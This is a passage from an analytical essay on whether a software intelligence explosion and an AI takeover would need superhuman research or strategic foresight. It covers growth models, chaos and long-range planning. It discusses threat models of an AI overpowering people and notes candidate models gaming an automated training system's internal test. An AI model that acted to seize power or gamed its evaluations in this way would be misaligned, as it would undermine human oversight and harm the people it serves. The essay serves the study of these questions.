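An AI wouldn't have to start by collecting new data. One commenter on Benthall's post thought that an AI with internet access would have a "data overhang", meaning far more data than it could process in a reasonable time. *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, however, describes such stocks as a one-off gain that AI developers have probably used up. Developers have since trained models on much of the public internet, so the overhang is presumably smaller than it was in 2017. But a model may not have learned everything it could from its training data.

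Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (*Physica Scripta*, 2017) is one published reply to the idea that data would hold AI back, though it cites Benthall only briefly. Like Benthall, Sotala treats intelligence as largely a matter of prediction. He considers an agent intelligent to the extent that it can learn from few observations which actions will best serve its goals. He therefore accepts something close to Benthall's ninth proposition but expects the limits to be much less restrictive.

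Sotala argues that an AI might need less data than people do. Some people learn much more than others from the same experience, and child prodigies can reach the level of adult professionals with far less practice. He sees no reason to think humans are close to the best possible learners, since human brains also have to fit through the birth canal and run on limited energy.

An AI could also get feedback from old records. Chess players study by guessing a grandmaster's next move and then looking it up, and an AI could do the same with recorded conversations. Sotala cites a 2015 study in which a program used people's Facebook likes to judge their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends did, which suggests that existing records can contain information that people miss.

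How much new data an AI needs depends on the subject. Sotala thinks it could master mathematics and software security with little outside interaction beyond finding relevant material, and AI systems have since solved long-open problems in mathematics. Physics would probably require new experiments. To predict people, an AI would need outside records to check its guesses, because a simulation based on its own beliefs about people could only reproduce those beliefs. So a lack of data would probably limit strategic prediction more than programming.

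How fast this could happen is less clear. In the abstract of a 2016 preprint, Sotala said it remained plausible that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks. In the abstract of the later manuscript, he left that out and said only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence. His evidence is more about whether AI could learn better than people than about how quickly it would reach that point.

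### Choosing and producing new data

A clever agent that needs new data can choose them well. Suppose that spinning the biased coin on a table exaggerates its bias, so that it lands heads 80% of the time, while a fair coin still lands heads half the time. Each spin then adds about 0.19 to the logarithm of the odds, nearly ten times as much as a toss, so about 25 spins provide as much evidence as 230 tosses. Thinking of spinning the coin is an example of research foresight.

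The agent can also collect data in parallel. If the mint makes a batch of coins with the same unknown bias, 230 people can each toss one coin at the same time. This still takes 230 tosses, but only a few seconds.

AI research suits both methods because an AI trying to improve AI has to observe computer programs, which it can run itself. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that handled the later stages of training for a language model with 30 billion parameters. Over several weeks and without human help, it proposed changes, launched training runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the top human entry, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000.

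At one point, candidate models set records on the system's internal test without doing any better on the external target. The system detected this and began to count high internal scores against a candidate. It was therefore gathering data and correcting its own predictions about what would work, which is the part of self-improvement that Benthall thought an AI couldn't do purely by itself. But people had set its goal and the range of changes it could try. It also needed the external results to find out that its internal test had become misleading, which supports Benthall's view that an AI cannot improve by reflection alone.

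*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) develops a formal version of that view. It relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that no amount of processing can add information about where the data came from. Sharpening a photograph, for example, cannot recover a number plate that the camera never captured. (This is part of the classical theory that Finzi and colleagues find inadequate for real observers, since it doesn't measure how much of the information they can use.)

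The paper concludes that self-improvement would require a system to build and test explicit models, such as programs, equations or causal theories. AI coding agents already write and test programs, so this requirement may not be much of an obstacle in AI research.

Outside data could also provide unlimited correction over time even if their share of all the data shrinks toward zero. If an AI gets one unit of outside data in the first generation, half a unit in the second, a third in the third and so on, the total amount of outside data grows without limit. Chen and colleagues report that nobody has worked out the smallest amount of outside data that would keep self-improvement going.

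### Which kind of prediction the argument requires

Benthall's ninth proposition is about prediction in whatever domain the AI is improving in. For an intelligence explosion, that domain is AI research, so the relevant ability is research foresight. Event forecasting and strategic prediction matter more for whether an AI could gain a decisive advantage, which Benthall accepts for the sake of argument.

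The argument doesn't show that research foresight has to be superhuman either. Benthall requires prediction to improve, and an AI that starts out worse than the best human researchers can improve a long way before it overtakes them. Even if it never judged ideas better than they do, it could still work faster, run more experiments and use better hardware. Some of these gains would count as better prediction in Benthall's model, because speed and data are two of its four factors. An intelligence explosion without better prediction in that broad sense is hard to imagine, but the AI wouldn't have to draw better conclusions than the best humans from the same evidence. It would have to only if tests were so slow or expensive that more speed and more copies couldn't make up for human-level judgement, as might happen with training runs that take months and most of a company's chips.

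## Growth models of AI research and where foresight enters them

More speed and more copies can make up for AI having only human-level judgement if they add research faster than improvements get harder to find. Economists compare these two rates with an equation they use to study how research drives economic growth. Several groups have applied it to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps improving its own algorithms and training methods on the same chips, and each improvement comes sooner than the last.

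### The growth equation

Let *A* be the level of AI software, on a scale where doubling *A* lets the same chips do twice as much intellectual work. In the standard model, it grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

*R* is the research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ reflects how well they work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams could do the same research twice, which would be mostly worthless. The exponent β reflects how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers would keep doubling the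 software at a steady pace. The higher β is, the more that pace slows.

As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. (The model counts a faster or abler researcher as several ordinary ones.) Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

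Progress now accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. Infinitely many such doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. If the first doubling took a month, *A* would become infinite after about 15 months, so this equation, like Bostrom's, can hold only for a while. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last.

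However, *r* shows only whether progress speeds up. If the first doubling takes a month, a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes about 7.5 months when *r* is 1.2 and about 17 months when it is 0.8. Either could be part of a fast takeoff. If the first doubling takes a year, the same improvement takes about 7.5 or 17 years, and neither is fast.

### What the history of software suggests about *r*

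Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated *r* for the research organisation Forethought. In their toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so that the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes 1.5 months. If each later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take eight months in total.

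These imaginary researchers never become better at choosing what to work on. Each one writes a paper a month throughout, and growth comes entirely from having more of them. So an intelligence explosion is at least mathematically possible without any improvement in foresight. Whether it could happen in practice depends on the real value of *r*.

It is possible to estimate *r* from history, because it is also the number of times software doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done on it doubles. Eth and Davidson mostly use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI:

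| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much data it needs) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's fields to advanced AI. But the 90% range for Epoch's estimate in that field runs from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes values at which progress would fizzle out. The estimate also uses the number of people publishing in the field as a rough measure of research effort. Eth and Davidson's own estimate, for algorithms in general, is even rougher. They compare a 28% yearly gain in efficiency with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

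They then adjust their estimate of *r* upwards. Fine-tuning a model after its main training, or making it run faster, multiplies the gains from better training algorithms and might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities as well as lower costs might double it again. Their best guess is that *r* is between 1 and 4, but they are very uncertain.

Even if *r* is above 1 today, it has to fall as software approaches the limits of the hardware. Eth and Davidson doubt that those limits are just above human level. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used close to 10²⁶. If that estimate is roughly right, AI training could become at least a hundred times more efficient just by matching how efficiently people learn.

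Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* extends this work with a more detailed model that includes the distance to the limits of software and the diminishing returns from parallel work, both of which the original timings left out. When *r* is 1.2, Eth and Davidson's formula makes each doubling about 11% shorter than the last, but accounting for diminishing returns from parallel work with a λ of 0.6 reduces this to about 7%.

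### Experiments need chips

The historical estimates all come from years in which computing power was growing quickly. Much of the progress that seems due to clever researchers may have come from running more and larger experiments. Each new generation of hardware may also have made some new discoveries easy, because nobody could have tried algorithms at that scale before. Both sources of progress would shrink if an AI had to improve itself on a fixed set of chips.

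In the equation, a strict limit on experiments would stop *R* from rising. Each doubling would then take 2^β times as long as the last, which is 41% longer if β is 0.5. Ten doublings would take about 75 times as long as the first, instead of 7.5 times without the limit. Such a limit would slow progress far more than raising β from 0.5 to 0.75 would.

Eth and Davidson take the objection seriously enough to lower their estimate of *r* to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30–60%, assuming that hardware stays constant once AI can do all AI research and that people don't intervene. They also suggest several ways around the bottleneck:

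1. More efficient software makes experiments cheaper, so the same chips can run more of them.
2. Researchers can run small experiments and work out what would happen in large ones.
3. With plenty of AI labour, a company can check each experiment for mistakes, concentrate on the most promising ideas and stop a run once the result is clear.
4. Research can shift towards work that needs few chips, such as writing better instructions for a model or better software around it.

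The simplest answer is that experiments could take less compute. If the number of useful experiments rises in proportion to *A*, *R* can keep rising too. But Eth and Davidson point out that small models may stop being informative as the best models get larger. An experiment on a model the size of GPT-3 might reveal little about a system many generations later.

The second and third suggestions involve research foresight. The toy example leaves out foresight, which becomes useful once experiments are scarce. It doesn't have to be superhuman to help. For example, OpenAI's human researchers accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power.

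Training time is a separate bottleneck. If every new model takes two months to train, a company can produce at most six generations a year, however good its research is. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 10% less time than the last, an infinite series of runs would fit into 20 months. With a 25% reduction each time, it would fit into eight. But shortening the runs uses up some of the efficiency gains that could have improved the next model. Davidson estimated that training delays would make the transition to superhuman AI take between one and three times as long. Foresight could help a company avoid wasting a run, but it couldn't make a good run finish sooner.

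METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive access to the company, provides some recent evidence on bottlenecks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found progress was about twice as fast as before, with no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop it accelerating further. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The finding also can't show what would happen on a fixed set of chips, since AI companies were still adding computing power in 2026.

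### How much testing foresight can replace

If one idea in 100 works and a researcher can't tell which, she needs about 100 tests on average to find one that does. If better judgement raises her success rate to one in 20, she needs about 20 tests, so her foresight has the same effect as five times the testing capacity. For a company whose experiments use all the capacity of its data centres, that would be like having five times as many chips for research.

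Better foresight is partly a way of testing ideas in one's head. Suppose 1% of ideas work, and someone draws five at random, always recognises the best and tests only that one. The test succeeds if at least one of the five works, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. With 100 ideas to choose from each time, the success rate rises to about 63%. The rate cannot exceed 100%, so even perfect foresight is worth at most 100 times the testing capacity in this example.

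Conversely, an AI with no better judgement than a person can compensate by running five times as many tests, if it has enough chips. Like the many small changes that Yudkowsky imagines, this works best when tests are quick and need little compute.

Foresight is much harder to replace when each test is a full-scale training run. A company that can afford four such runs a year would wait five years on average for a success if one idea in 20 works, and 25 years if one in 100 does. It could cut the 25-year wait to about one year without any foresight by buying 25 times as many chips, but it might not be able to get them within the time that a fast takeoff allows.

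More testing capacity also doesn't help much when one result determines what to test next. If a project needs ten successes in a row and every test takes a month, it will take at least ten months even if the company can run a million tests at once. Better foresight about which tests will work can get the project below ten months only if it's reliable enough for the company to skip some tests and build on unconfirmed results.

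Errors in testing make foresight somewhat more valuable. Suppose a test passes every good idea but also 5% of bad ones. If researchers test 100 random ideas and only one is good, about six will pass, including the good one. If foresight helps them choose ideas so that one in 20 is good, about ten of 100 will pass, and half of those will be good. Repeating the tests would weed out most of the bad ideas that passed, which is easy if each test takes an hour but expensive if it uses a quarter of the year's computing budget.

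In the growth equation, a researcher whose ideas work five times as often counts as up to five researchers. With λ = 0.6, five times as much research input makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, though the gain could be closer to five if well-chosen experiments overlap less than extra researchers do. The speedup shortens every doubling by the same factor but doesn't change *r*. A one-off jump to superhuman foresight could therefore make a takeoff much faster without making progress accelerate.

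Foresight changes *r* only if it keeps improving along with the software. When β is 0.75, foresight would have to double in value at least once for every four doublings of *A* to raise *r* from 0.8 to 1. When β is 0.5, *r* is already above 1, and progress accelerates even if foresight never improves.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's model includes foresight as a separate factor, research taste. Research effort in the model is taste multiplied by the number of experiments a company can carry out. The project measures taste by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment. Before August 2026, Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, estimated that the best researcher at a leading AI company gets 3.7 times as much value per experiment as the median one.

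The model has three stages. In the first stage, AI takes over all of a company's coding. In the second, its research taste matches the best human researcher's, and it can then do all AI research. The project calls this a "Superhuman AI Researcher", although its taste is not yet superhuman. In the third stage, its taste exceeds any human's.

As coding becomes automated in this model, it matters less, because the company can soon write code for far more experiments than its chips can run. Further acceleration has to come mainly from better research taste. The AI Futures Project asks whether better taste alone could make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, a scenario it calls a "taste-only singularity". This can happen only if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

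In the median case of the December 2025 version, taste doubles 0.248 times for every doubling of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The value of β is 0.315. Because 0.248 is lower than 0.315, there is no taste-only singularity, and each doubling of research speed takes

$$2^{(0.315/0.248)-1} \approx 1.2$$

times as long as the last. But taste would need to improve only 27% faster to reach the threshold. The uncertainty about these numbers is large enough that doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations.

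In the project's previous model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The new model gives a less aggressive result, mostly because the forecasters changed their estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. They based the new estimate on how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various other measures. This evidence is indirect, since a skill like chess may improve at a very different rate from a skill like choosing experiments.

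The forecasters also disagree with one another. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Lifland raised his estimate of how steeply taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing early results from a test of research taste. He also raised the advantage of the best researcher over the median from 3.7 to 4. Together, these changes make taste improve about 16% faster, all else equal, but December's median case needs 27% to reach the threshold. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, already used a slope of 3, which would be more than enough.

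Nobody has been able to check how the scale continues beyond the best human. In the model, each further step above the median multiplies the value of an experiment by the same amount. If the best researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as the median researcher, an AI three times as far above the median would get 3.7³, or about 51 times as much. The real gain may be much smaller, as the example of the 100 ideas shows. The model includes a limit on taste, but no one knows where that limit is.

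Parts of the model other than taste are also uncertain. The researcher who built METR's simpler model found that one assumption about how AI handles longer tasks could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since added two other ways to estimate that date, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one based on AI companies' revenue. They give similar dates, which makes the forecast of automated coding somewhat more reliable but doesn't help much in estimating how quickly taste would improve afterwards.

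Events then moved faster than the model had predicted. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's assessment to calculate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its past rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. All the forecasters now expect AI to match the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow it down.

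They estimate this date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste linearly gives July or September 2027. Keeping only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times gives a median of February 2027, while extrapolating researchers' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. In the median of the selected simulations, AI had only the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The speed-up so far is therefore compatible with quite ordinary foresight, although the forecasters inferred this level of taste from the model and nobody measured it directly.

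It is less clear whether the acceleration will build on itself. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. A single speed-up of 1.7 times can't show that the acceleration is building on itself, because a one-off gain in coding speed would look the same at first. Researchers would need several measurements over time to tell whether each doubling took less time than the last.

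### Holding foresight at the level of the best human

If AI takes over all AI research but never becomes better than the best human at choosing experiments, this limit might make no difference in the standard model. The AI researchers in Eth and Davidson's toy example have fixed judgement, and their number can still grow explosively.

The test is harder to apply to Eth and Davidson's real estimates of *r*, because they count a more able AI as more software, and some of that added ability could be better foresight. Removing the whole adjustment for new abilities would cut *r* in half, lowering the range for fixed hardware from 0.5–2 to 0.25–1. Progress would then not accelerate anywhere in that range, since each doubling would take at least as long as the last. But this removes too much, because an AI could become better at programming or mathematics while its foresight stayed the same. The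 right reduction is probably somewhere between zero and half.

The AI Futures Project's model makes the test easier, because taste is a separate quantity. One can let it rise to the level of the best human and then hold it there. If chips are fixed and coding is no longer a constraint, research effort stops rising, and each doubling of software takes 2^0.315 times as long as the last, or about 24% longer. If taste keeps improving at the median rate, each doubling of software takes only about 5% longer. (The 20% given earlier was for doublings of research speed, each of which takes about four doublings of software.)

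The table compares the time needed for a thousandfold improvement in software under each set of assumptions, with chips fixed throughout:

| Assumptions | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| More AI researchers, β = 0.5, fixed foresight | 7% shorter | 7.5 months |
| More AI researchers, β = 0.75, fixed foresight | 11% longer | 17 months |
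| Fixed number of experiments, β = 0.5, fixed foresight | 41% longer | 75 months |
| AI Futures median values, improving taste | 5% longer | 12 months |
| AI Futures median values, fixed taste | 24% longer | 32 months |

Fixed foresight is compatible with rapid progress in the first two rows, where adding AI researchers adds research. Fixing foresight matters much more when chips limit the number of experiments. With the AI Futures Project's median values, the thousandfold improvement in software takes 32 months instead of 12 if taste stays at the level of the best human. Companies would probably keep buying chips during that time, which would speed up progress again. But that improvement might not be enough for superintelligence.

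METR's simpler model, in which AI becomes vastly more efficient by 2035, is weaker evidence than it may seem that a takeoff can happen without superhuman foresight. It doesn't treat research taste and software engineering as separate skills, so nobody can hold one fixed while the other grows. Its author also regards it as a model of when AI will automate research, not of how quickly superintelligence would follow.

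In these calculations, whether a takeoff requires superhuman foresight depends on the deadline. If a thousandfold improvement were enough for superintelligence and the first doubling took a month, a takeoff could happen within three years under the AI Futures Project's median values, even if foresight stayed at the level of the best human. A takeoff within two years would require superhuman foresight, more chips or a way to learn more from each experiment other than choosing experiments better. If the first doubling took two weeks, human-level foresight would be enough for the two-year deadline too.

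## Chaos, long horizons and whether gaining power requires foresight

Growth models estimate how able AI might become, but not how much power that ability would bring. Some critics accept that AI will far surpass people at many tasks and still doubt that it could overpower them, because they think the world is too unpredictable. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. To overpower its rivals, an AI would have to carry out long-range plans.
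2. Such plans give it an advantage only if it can foresee their results better than its rivals can.
3. Nobody can foresee much of the world at long range, however intelligent they are.
4. So greater intelligence would bring an AI little extra power.

Chaos theory supports the claim that long-range prediction has limits. Most of the disagreement is about how far people are from those limits, and whether gaining power requires plans that depend on long-range prediction at all.

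### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) analyses a simplified game of pinball in which a ball bounces between three round posts on a flat, frictionless board. Each post has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two posts is 5 cm. The player tries to keep the ball among the posts for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance *db*. The ball then meets the curved post at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way, so it leaves in a direction that is off by an angle of at least 2*db*/*R*. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next post, the error is at least

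$$L \times \frac{2\,db}{R} = 5\,db$$

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to about 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a post, so the ball could miss a post that the player expected it to hit in the middle.

Better equipment helps only a little. Someone who knows the ball's starting position to a hundredth of a millimetre can predict about four bounces. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely adds only about four more, because each extra bounce requires five times more precision. Greater precision stops helping at around the size of an atom, because quantum mechanics then makes the ball's velocity less certain as its position becomes more certain. Thinking harder doesn't help, because the rules of motion are simple and the player already knows them.

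Weather is chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson put the limit for detailed forecasts at about ten days, after which simulations do worse than the historical average for the place. Those averages remain useful for longer horizons. For example, we can look up how often it usually rains in Paris in spring, even though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next spring. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that people have missed, although in some systems even the averages change unpredictably.

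People can fail to predict something for reasons other than chaos. The slow movement of rock deep in the Earth may be chaotic, but AI Impacts doubts that small errors there could become important in less than 100,000 years. Earthquakes are hard to predict partly because nobody can measure what is happening inside a fault. Better instruments might therefore greatly improve predictions of earthquakes, but not of a pinball's thirteenth bounce.

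The human brain is the most important chaotic system for strategic prediction. According to AI Impacts, errors in predicting chaotic neurons typically grow large in less than a second, so where a brain behaves chaotically, even the best possible copy would soon stop matching the original. People can still predict each other fairly well, partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place, though an AI that works very differently from a brain might find that harder. A plan may be quite safe if it depends on someone wanting to keep her job, though it is almost certain to fail if it depends on her exact words next Tuesday.

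### From limited prediction to limited intelligence

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes at length, argues that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be, because intelligent decisions depend on predictions and prediction has limits. The computing power needed to simulate the world exactly grows exponentially with how far ahead the simulation runs. A simplified simulation needs less, but its errors accumulate. Beyond some point the future becomes "too misty to compute any more", even with a faster computer.

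Lawrence compares the limit on intelligence to machining, where no tool can cut a part with infinite precision. Machine tools still became far more precise than human hands, and he expects the limit on intelligence to be a long way above the human level.

Sotala also doubts that people are near the limits of prediction, and cites research suggesting that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps, probably because human working memory is small. Computer models can handle thousands of variables, but getting them to combine very different kinds of knowledge is harder. Whether something is predictable also depends on the forecaster's tools. For example, weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology.

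Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is about a thousand times as large as people's initial error. People can then forecast about ten days ahead, and an AI that starts with a thousandth of their error can forecast about 20 days ahead. Both do well on questions about tomorrow and can only guess about next year, so the AI has a large advantage only on questions about the days in between. That advantage could earn a commodity trader a lot of money, but it would be of little direct use in planning a ten-year campaign.

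### Returns that shrink with the horizon

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), Barak and Edelman accept that a future AI may far outperform people in many fields, including software engineering and parts of science. But they base their case on the claim that processing more information helps less as the prediction horizon lengthens. Over short horizons, sophisticated methods beat simple ones by a wide margin. Over long enough ones, neither does better than a rule of thumb, such as assuming that next year will be an average year. The advantage disappears sooner when the outcome depends on many people who are hard to predict.

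They therefore distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. A program, a scientific paper or the design of a bridge is a short-term goal in their sense, because other people can judge the result on its own merits. The bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A strategy for a company or a country is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge it with confidence until someone has tried it. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be much better than people at engineering, but only slightly better, if at all, at running a company. (Part of their evidence is a comparison of test scores across occupations in Sweden.)

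The line between the two is not always clear, because research can also involve long-term bets. One reader who commented on the Barak and Edelman essay gave the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Richard Hamilton had outlined a way to prove it, but it wasn't obvious that his approach would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. If AI were no better than people at such bets, that could slow both the growth of its abilities and its path to power. This limit would matter less where experiments are quick, as in much AI research.

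Barak and Edelman also explain why an AI might struggle to learn long-term strategy. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a reward when they work. If every step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the system will get through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. A system learning to run a company also can't return to an earlier point and try a different decision, as a chess program can.

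This is less of an obstacle when feedback arrives along the way. For example, the AI system that spent weeks training a language model by itself could read the results of each run before deciding what to do next. Long tasks of that kind are more like a series of short ones. Founding a company is much harder to practise if it takes ten years to see whether the company succeeds.

### The chief executive and the adviser

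Barak and Edelman imagine two competing companies, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and AI advisers. An adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human can understand the reason and check later whether market share has risen.

An AI chief executive would be worth having only if it could find better strategies than any an adviser could explain. In chess, a program may sacrifice its queen because it has found an answer to every possible reply, and the only full explanation may be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves. A company that followed such a strategy would have to trust the AI blindly, perhaps for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would work in business, where events are much less predictable than in chess.

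Suppose a company's plan covers almost everything, but each month there is a 10% chance of a surprise that it doesn't cover. The plan has a 28% chance of lasting a year and about a 0.2% chance of lasting five. Working out more contingencies in advance is a waste of effort if something outside the plan will soon happen anyway.

An AI chief executive might instead have superhuman intuition that it couldn't explain. Barak and Edelman don't rule this out, but they saw no evidence for it in the deep learning of 2022.

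Sotala agrees that no AI could make a single plan that covered every possibility. He thinks people get the idea of such a plan from fictional masterminds and are right to reject it as unrealistic. But expert game players can't work out a winning strategy from the first move, and they still beat novices because they respond better as the game develops. Skill also improves the odds in poker and war, even though both are very uncertain.

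Sotala also cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's argument that the consequences of a surprise may be easier to predict than the surprise itself. For example, forecasters may have had no way to foresee the attacks of September 11, 2001, but after the attacks they could have estimated the chance that the United States would threaten the Taliban. In the example of the company's plan, if an AI made a new plan within an hour of each surprise and a rival took a month, the AI's speed would give it an advantage even if both could predict equally far ahead.

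### Whom the AI would be competing with

The human chief executive could have AI advisers that respond just as quickly. Barak and Edelman think this is the right comparison, because an AI that tried to take over would face people equipped with the AI of the time. A powerful AI with long-term goals could therefore take over only if, in several important areas, such AIs were far more useful than AIs with only short-term goals. If AIs with short-term goals can do most of the engineering, research and computer security, people can have nearly all the same advantages.

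AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that people equipped with such tools could compete with a superintelligence. Many of the tasks people do badly don't seem inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems, where finding good rules of thumb can take a lot of skill. On this view, Barak and Edelman show that the gap between people with tools and a superintelligence may be smaller than expected, but not that it is close to zero.

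A small gap might still not be enough for a fast takeover. Suppose an AI-run company grows by 12% a year and a human-led one by 10%. If they start at the same size, the AI-run company will be less than 6% larger after three years and about twice as large after 40. A slight strategic advantage could therefore matter a lot in the long run without being decisive within the few years of a fast takeoff.

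In the discussion under Barak and Edelman's essay, one critic objected that chaos erases information about the starting point only in systems that settle into a stable pattern, as weather varies around a climate. Wealth and technology have instead been growing for centuries, and an AI could plan to accumulate both without predicting any particular year. Barak answered that simple rules are usually the best way to predict the long-term part of such trends, so greater intelligence adds little. He may well be right about prediction, but a company that can make better chips has an advantage over one that only knows they will be valuable.

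It's also unclear how long the human would contribute anything. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone. There seems to have been no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would no longer help. If the same happened in business, a human chief executive might keep the job while the AI adviser made every decision. Barak and Edelman would reply that business is less predictable than chess, but that is the claim in dispute. Human leaders might have another advantage, because other people would be more willing to trust and work with them.

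The comparison also assumes that people's AI tools do what people want. Several commenters doubted this because chatbots often misunderstand instructions, and even a short-term goal such as "keep this network secure" is hard to define precisely. Barak replied that people can catalogue and check security flaws, and that attackers and defenders would both have AI to help find them. Sotala also notes that people could use specialised AI against a more general one, but he doesn't try to predict who would win.

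Another commenter argued that an AI with no advantage in long-term planning wouldn't rely on it, and would instead choose a simple plan that made the most of its engineering skill. A reader of the Barak and Edelman essay pointed out that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, while the essay's case depends on showing that no such strategy exists. That is logically fair, but the AI also has to recognise the right strategy, and trying the wrong one could set it back seriously.

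These replies depend on whether the AI's skills other than prediction exceed those of the tools humans use, and on whether people can rely on those tools. None of the replies requires an AI to predict events better than the best humans do.

### Whether the argument proves too much

One critic of arguments from chaos suggests replacing "AI" with "people". The arguments would then imply that people can't achieve very much, because chaotic systems are common, nobody can predict them well, and achieving goals requires prediction. But people have travelled to the Moon and live in Antarctica. Someone who still thinks chaos would stop AI has to argue that people have already found most of the useful regularities in the world. That would be hard to show, especially without also ruling out much further human progress.

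This objection doesn't affect the pinball calculation. Heninger and Johnson claim only that some tasks have a low limit, and they expect AI to have plenty of room to surpass people at many others. The objection does apply to the argument that chaos alone means AI could never become much more powerful than people, but it doesn't show how many regularities remain to be found.

Another commenter distinguished being far more capable than people from knowing everything. An AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually able people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, would be far more capable than humanity, but it still could not foresee the thirteenth bounce of a pinball.

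### Steering instead of forecasting

People can become very good at pinball even though it is chaotic. Heninger explains that professional players catch the ball on their flippers, then aim it carefully at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. They avoid the parts of the board where the ball's path is chaotic. One player can therefore score far more than another even though neither can predict more than a few bounces. (Some of the ramps release extra balls after a while, which Heninger guesses is the designers' way of bringing the chaos back.)

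Some systems can also be controlled even though nobody can predict them far ahead. Nobody can say which way a broom standing on its end will fall, but many people can balance one on their hand by moving the hand as the broom tips. Suppose a pinball player could nudge the ball after every bounce so that it started each crossing no more than 1 mm off course. The error would grow to about 5 mm by the next post, and the next nudge would bring it back to 1 mm. She could keep this up for thousands of bounces without ever predicting more than one bounce ahead.

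Engineers can make some chaotic systems predictable in this way. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, can swing chaotically, but vibrating it quickly enough can hold it upright. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control even the weather, for example by seeding clouds, although they would have to adjust their interventions every day as new errors grew.

Steering requires predicting only as far ahead as the next correction. A driver has to predict where the car will be in a few seconds, not where every other car will be in an hour. The driver also has to see the road, have working brakes and react in time. An AI would likewise need good information about events and enough influence to change them. If it lost either for long, chaos would soon undo its earlier work.

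Corrections can also make up for uncertain steps in a plan. Suppose a plan has ten steps that each work 90% of the time. If any failure ends the plan, its chance of success is about 35%. If the planner can try each step up to three times, and the attempts are independent, that chance rises to about 99%. The planner could also look for a shorter plan. A plan with three such steps would succeed about 73% of the time without any retries.

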